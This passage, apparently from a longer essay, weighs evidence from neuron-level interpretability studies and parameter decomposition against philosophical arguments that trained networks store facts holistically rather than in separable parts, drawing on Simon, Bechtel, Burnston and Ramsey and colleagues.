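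For several years most interpretability researchers accepted something like this premise. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An automated project at OpenAI that year could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

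That figure comes from Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues for nearly the opposite view. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

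Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But someone has to decide what counts as one job and how weak an activation to consider, and the essay warns against treating 90% as precise. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also reflects better tools, a different measure and different models.

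*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper, used a more demanding procedure on one model. Tigges and colleagues set out three results that would have counted against neurons as units. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or might have descriptions too vague to predict when they fire.

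None of these was generally true. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

Telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy, so the 73% is the more impressive result. But it covers only strong activations, and the descriptions get worse as activations get weaker. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the weak ones can't account for most of the model's performance, even if, as an advocate of integration could say, they are where everything depends on everything else.

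In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the list of numbers that the layers pass along. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The topics would seem unrelated if one looked only at what makes the neuron fire.

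One study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When the researchers switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were less local, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

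These findings seriously weaken the premise that units have no individual meaning, at least for recent language models. They also count against integration, since in an integrated system nobody could describe one part's job separately from the rest. They do not show that each fact has its own part. The "John" neuron helps with at least two otherwise unrelated facts, so those facts share the weights that carry its output. Removing those weights to erase one fact might well damage the other.

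Neurons are not the best units in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations gave fuller and clearer explanations than single neurons did. Each of these directions combines many neurons, but it is still a part. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that a network can have perfectly distinct features that don't line up with its neurons.

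Unreadable neurons are weak evidence for integration, because a network with separate parts would also have them if those parts didn't line up with its neurons. Readable neurons are stronger evidence against integration, because an integrated network should have few of them.

### The observations compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each observation would be under each explanation of a failed decomposition. An observation helps us choose between two explanations when its entries for them differ.

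| Observation | Failed search | Too little compute | Separate but not sparse | Integrated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of VPD gives a poor result | likely | likely | likely | likely |
| VPD reliably finds realistic sparse mechanisms planted in similar networks | unlikely | unlikely | likely | likely |
| Results keep improving as the budget grows | possible | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
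| The active share stays high at every budget | possible | unlikely | likely | likely |
| Each random seed gives different parts | likely | likely | likely | likely |
| On single inputs, every removal adds some error | possible | possible | likely | likely |
| Parts with unrelated jobs interact strongly | possible | possible | unlikely | likely |
| The effects of active parts mostly add up | possible | possible | likely | unlikely |
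| Small edits often change one behaviour and little else | likely | likely | likely | unlikely |
| Most neurons have a job that can be described alone | possible | possible | possible | unlikely |

Interaction, additivity and editing can separate the last two columns, but a high active share and gradual damage can't, however carefully researchers measure them. Those first three are therefore the tests to run once planted mechanisms and larger budgets have made a failed search and a lack of compute unlikely explanations. The entries in the last column are mostly guesses at present, and negative controls would show whether they are right.

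The rows are not independent, either. Suppose three observations are each twice as likely in an integrated network as in one with separate mechanisms. If they were independent, together they would raise even odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But a bad decomposition that mixed several mechanisms in each part could produce strong interactions, unstable parts and gradual damage. The three observations together might then be little stronger evidence than one alone, which would raise even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. LoRA edits and studies of single neurons don't use VPD's parts, so a mistake in the decomposition can't distort their results in the same way.

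## Whether an integrated network would confirm holistic storage

Suppose the rival explanations of a failed decomposition have been ruled out. VPD finds realistic mechanisms planted in similar networks, bigger budgets don't help, parts with unrelated jobs interact strongly, and nobody can edit one behaviour without disturbing others. The network is then probably an integrated system. Integration mainly concerns how a network's parts work together, while the no-parts reading is a claim about what the network stores, so integration doesn't by itself confirm holistic storage, though a defender of that view would say it does. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about a similar inference, from a failure to take a system apart to the conclusion that it only works as a whole.

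### Nearly decomposable systems

The central concept, near decomposability, comes from Herbert Simon. He wrote in 1962 that in many complex systems, interactions within subsystems matter much more than those between them. Bechtel sets out Simon's two conditions in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through their overall behaviour.

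Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms at different temperatures. If heat passes between the two halves of a room 100 times as easily as between rooms, temperature differences within a room disappear about 100 times as fast. We can ignore the rest of the building when predicting a room's temperature over the next few minutes, and we need only the average temperature of each of the other rooms when predicting it over the next day.

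Simon also argued that such systems should be common. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces and who face a 1% chance of interruption at each step. One has to start again after any interruption, so he finishes only about $0.99^{1000}$ of his attempts, or 4 in 100,000. The other builds stable units of ten pieces and completes about $0.99^{10}$ of the units he starts, or 90%. Simon thought evolution would favour the second method.

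This argument gives us little reason to expect separate parts in a trained network. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights together, and interrupting it doesn't undo earlier adjustments. Bechtel doubts that the argument even describes evolution very well. Mitochondria were probably once independent bacteria, but they have since lost some of their genes to the cell's nucleus and come to depend on proteins that the cell makes. He thinks evolution more often begins with a fairly uniform structure whose regions gradually specialise, which is closer to what happens in training.

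Near-decomposability is nevertheless a standard working assumption in biology. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) describes a pattern that he and Robert Richardson had found in the history of several sciences. Researchers often begin with simple localization, which assigns a whole ability to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. When this proves too crude, they turn to complex localization, which divides the ability into tasks, assigns each task to a different component and assumes that results pass in one direction. If they then discover that later components also feed back to earlier ones, they have what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

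The macaque monkey's visual system is integrated in this sense. A 1991 map by Felleman and van Essen shows 32 brain regions with roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible, and most run in both directions. Yet some regions mainly process colour, others shape and others movement.

Bechtel and Richardson's integrated systems still have parts with distinct functions. The integration that would explain a failed decomposition is a much stronger kind, in which nobody could describe one part's function without describing the rest. Dense connections and feedback are evidence only for the weaker kind.

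### Integrated processing, separate memories

Even complete dependence among a network's units would not show that its memories lack parts. McClelland and Rumelhart's eight-unit module, which stored the patterns $p$ and $q$, fell into two unconnected blocks. Now add a third trace by hand, for the pattern $r=(+,-,-,+,-,+,+,-)$:

$$w_{ij}=c\,(p_ip_j+q_iq_j+r_ir_j)\qquad(i\neq j)$$

Three numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$ can't add up to zero, so all 56 connections are now in use. Every unit influences every other unit.

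If this module receives only the first four signs of $p$, each of the other four units gets an input of $4c\,p_i$, which restores the missing half. The traces of $q$ and $r$ contribute nothing to this input, because $q$ and $r$ each agree with $p$ on two of the first four signs and disagree on the other two. Deleting both traces, or all of one and half of the other, leaves the input unchanged.

Once the whole pattern is active, the idle traces interfere slightly, reducing the size of the input to each unit from $7c$ to $5c$ but never reversing its sign. The memories hardly depend on one another, even though the units do so completely.

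A network can have separate parts for some of what it stores even if a general decomposition fails on it. A defender could fairly reply that a good decomposition method would find these three traces, so a network on which it fails must be different, but that difference may not extend to everything the network stores. For example, a network might have 1,000 rank-one pieces that every input needs and 100 more that each hold a single fact. Ordinary text would use 1,000 of the 1,100 pieces, or 91%, so the network would count as lacking separable sparse mechanisms. But anyone who found the other 100 could erase those facts one at a time.

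The definition of genuine absence also covers only simple parts, which have low rank and span few matrices. On the no-parts reading, there are no complicated parts either. A fact might have a removable part made of hundreds of pieces in every layer. Such a part would refute the no-parts reading, even though it could never count as simple under VPD.

An integrated network would still help Ramsey and colleagues' argument about belief. The argument concerns networks with no separate parts for individual propositions, and nobody has shown that Network A or B is such a network. If every good attempt to decompose a trained network failed, that network would be a far better example.

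### The inference from failure to holism

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls the step from failed decomposition to holism a "holist inference". In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If a system is decomposable, one can say what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system.
2. In this system, what a part does depends on the context, on its interactions with other parts or on the structure of the whole.
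3. So the system is not decomposable.
4. Explaining it therefore requires a description of the whole system instead of a list of parts and their functions.

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, maintain that neuroscience already has explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. According to Burnston, they say such explanations cover cognitive abilities as well as disorders of brain connectivity such as schizophrenia and autism. They don't deny that brains have parts or that some behaviour is decomposable, but they hold that the pattern of connections and its changes over time explain these abilities and disorders.

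The second step is true of single weights. A weight in Network A may tip a hidden unit from off to on for one proposition and make almost no difference for another, because the rest of the input has already turned the unit fully on. We can't describe what that weight does without mentioning the others. But this only rules out single weights as the parts, which is the shared-weight reading again. A holist would have to show the same of every larger part one might construct from the weights.

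The fourth step also needs more than a failed decomposition, because holists usually offer an alternative explanation, and a failed run of VPD doesn't provide one. In one of Burnston's examples, two properties of a whole social network, its tendency to form clusters and the short distances between its members, explain how fast a disease spreads. The equivalent for a language model would be an overall property of the weights that predicted which facts the model gets right, or how much damage an edit does.

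Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, adds that failing to localize a function can be more informative than succeeding. Failure may mean that researchers have divided the task wrongly, or not finely enough. They may even have misidentified what they were trying to explain, as they would have with Network A if it stored two or three rules instead of sixteen propositions. Ylikoski accepts that repeated failure should eventually raise doubts about near-decomposability. But he thinks it would take more than that to show that the brain is an undivided whole, partly because nobody knows how to study such a system. That difficulty is a good reason to keep looking for parts, but it isn't evidence that they exist, and it becomes a less persuasive reason as better searches fail.

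### Parts whose jobs change with the context

Burnston calls the first step atomism and agrees that complex systems refute it. His alternative, contextualism, allows a part to do different things in different contexts, as long as researchers can say what it does in each one, and as long as different parts change their functions in different ways.

One of his examples is MT, a visual area that neuroscientists long regarded as specialised for motion. About 94% of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth, so it can't be divided into a motion region and a depth region. In another study, Canolty and colleagues recorded the same cells in the motor cortex of monkeys during two tasks, reaching for a target and moving a cursor through a brain–computer interface. The timing of each cell's firing relative to a background rhythm followed a different reliable pattern in each task. Burnston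 concludes that the cells have two functions rather than none.

Weights can behave in much the same way. Take the earlier matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

in a network that passes on the result unchanged. In one context it receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and in another it receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with all four inputs equally common. A rank-one part can be idle on at most one of the four, because its output is zero along only a single line of inputs. At least two such parts are necessary to make up $W$, so any fixed list of parts needs an average of at least

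$$\frac{2\times 3}{4}=1.5$$

parts per input. But if the list can change with the context, one can use $P$ and $Q$ in the first and the two columns of $W$ in the second. Then every input needs exactly one part.

VPD lets different inputs use different parts, but it requires a single list of parts for all text. It could therefore fail on a network that Burnston would call decomposable. Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition for CSS is closer to what he means, since it only needs to work within one kind of text.

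Contextualism can also make decomposition too easy. For any matrix and any single non-zero input $x$,

$$W=\underbrace{\frac{Wx\,x^\top}{x^\top x}}_{\text{does everything}}+\underbrace{W\Big(I-\frac{x\,x^\top}{x^\top x}\Big)}_{\text{does nothing}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first part has rank one at most and produces the whole output for $x$, while the second produces zero. If every input counted as a context of its own, every matrix would decompose perfectly, and the result would be no more informative than a lookup table.

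There must therefore be far fewer contexts than inputs, and the parts must work on new inputs. Burnston says a useful description has to separate the changes of context that alter a part's function from those that don't. MT, for example, represents depth whether or not an object is moving. For a language model, researchers could choose the contexts and parts using half of the text and test them on the other half.

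A network that passed this test would have separate parts for its functions, at least within each context, but it's less clear whether it would have them for individual beliefs. It might store the fact that dogs have fur in one part for text about pets and in a completely different part for text about coats. Ramsey and colleagues assume that a belief is one lasting thing, active on some occasions and idle on others. It's hard to see what would make two unrelated parts the same belief, except that they lead to the same answers. Burnston's reply therefore blocks the general inference to holism, but a defender of holism could accept it and still hold that stored facts have no parts of their own. Burnston doesn't claim that every system is decomposable.

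### What the early critics proposed

Many early critics of Ramsey and colleagues looked for separate beliefs outside groups of weights. Some, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested that beliefs might be activation patterns, since each proposition produces its own pattern in the four hidden units of Network A. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives.

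Other critics, including Ned Block and Frank Jackson, suggested that the belief is something like the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern. A network can have many dispositions at once, including ones it isn't exercising, just as a dry sugar cube is still disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but they saw no way for one to be at work in a particular inference while another was idle. They considered the dispositions "functionally inseparable" because the same weights give rise to all of them. But inseparability doesn't follow from sharing weights. In the eight-unit module, the dispositions to restore $p$, $q$ and $r$ all depend on the same 56 weights, and each can still be removed separately.

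In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers a proposal by Andy Clark that doesn't require separate states. Clark would identify the cause of an action by asking what would have happened without each belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but she still would have without the belief that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats wasn't, however the network in her head stores them.

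Stich objects that this test fails when two beliefs could each have led to the same result. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knew the train wasn't running and concluded from this that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part.

Stich's objection is most damaging when the two beliefs have no separate parts, because one then cannot check which part was active. An integrated network would also be a problem for Clark's test, which requires a version of the network that lacks one belief but is otherwise the same. Retraining Network A without "Dogs have fur" would probably change most of its weights, and each new run would change them differently. Clark could choose the smallest change that removed the belief and kept all the others.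 But an integrated network may not allow such a change, and if it does, it is less integrated than it seemed.

The counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* has a similar limit. If Forster and Saidel's network works as they intended, it shows that distributed storage can be separable, which answers a general argument from distributed storage. But if every good search for parts in a particular network has failed, the counterexample can't show that this network is separable anyway.

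Egan thinks a belief can play a causal role without having its own part of the network, so she would not need to find any parts. To refute her, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations have no effects of their own, which they don't try to do. She also suggests that a network's connection strengths and learning history might explain the beliefs a person holds all the time, while its hidden activations might explain the beliefs in use at the moment.

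### Whether activations could supply the missing parts

Egan's division of labour suggests that a network could have separate beliefs in its activations even if its weights had no separate parts. But distinct activation patterns alone wouldn't be enough for separate beliefs. The sixteen propositions have different codes, so even an untrained copy of Network A would almost certainly give each one its own hidden pattern.

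A feature that researchers could suppress without disturbing anything else would be more impressive. Suppose that one direction in a matrix's output carries a single feature, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Suppressing the feature has the same effect as removing one part of the matrix:

$$W=u\,u^\top W+(I-u\,u^\top)\,W$$

The part $u\,u^\top W$ has rank one. If $W$ is the two-by-two matrix and $u$ points along (1, 1), this part is $P$ and the rest is $Q$.

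If all the features in the output are perpendicular, the matrix splits into one such part per feature. When a feature is absent, its part adds nothing to the output, so it can be partly or fully removed. If each feature is present on only a few inputs, each part is therefore needed on only those few. If every matrix in a network had outputs of this kind, the network's weights would contain separable sparse mechanisms.

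Activations could therefore have separate parts when the weights had none only if their features were less simple than this. The features might overlap, so that suppressing one partly removed another. They might be present nearly all the time. Or several matrices might contribute to each feature, and their contributions might cancel out when the feature was absent.

Even then, researchers might be able to tell which features the network had used to reach an answer, which would settle the question about Clouseau. They might also be able to block one feature whenever it appeared, but whatever the network had learned about it would still be in the weights, mixed up with everything else. Separate activations could show that a belief is active on one occasion and idle on another, but not that the network could lose that belief and keep the rest, which Ramsey and colleagues thought common sense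 also required.

### Must there be something to find?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much structure to expect in a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. The explanation must give the right outputs, and its steps must match the network's activations layer by layer.

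Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains a suitable kind of explanatory knowledge. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The main threat to the principle would be "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which no human could ever grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle necessary for the field to succeed, but they state that they don't argue for its truth. Researchers' need for the principle is not evidence that it is true, so the principle can't count against holistic storage.

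Being understandable is also different from having separate parts. A network that multiplies its input by $W$ has no sparse mechanisms when inputs come from every direction, but anyone who knows some algebra can understand it completely. A network could also split cleanly into thousands of removable parts that all used concepts alien to us. Size probably matters, though. Simon suspected that complex systems without nearly separate subsystems would largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. If he was right, an integrated language model would count against explanatory optimism as well as parameter decomposition.

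Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat the choice of parts as an open question and object to the idea that a network has one true decomposition for researchers to discover. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which may vary with the researcher's purpose.

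Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a good explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, including how precise it needs to be. But they also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. If they are right, a thorough search that found no parts would be evidence about the structure of that explanation. For Williams and colleagues, the same result would be evidence only about parts that add up to the weights and can be removed in any combination, and researchers might do better with another kind of part.

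A researcher's purpose determines which test a part has to pass, but not whether it passes. So although critics of holistic storage can keep proposing new kinds of parts forever, as a defender could complain, each proposal can still fail. For example, dividing the network coarsely into grammar and geography doesn't help someone who wants to erase only the fact that Paris is the capital of France, however well that division explains the model's behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues also need parts as fine as single facts, because people can forget one fact at a time.
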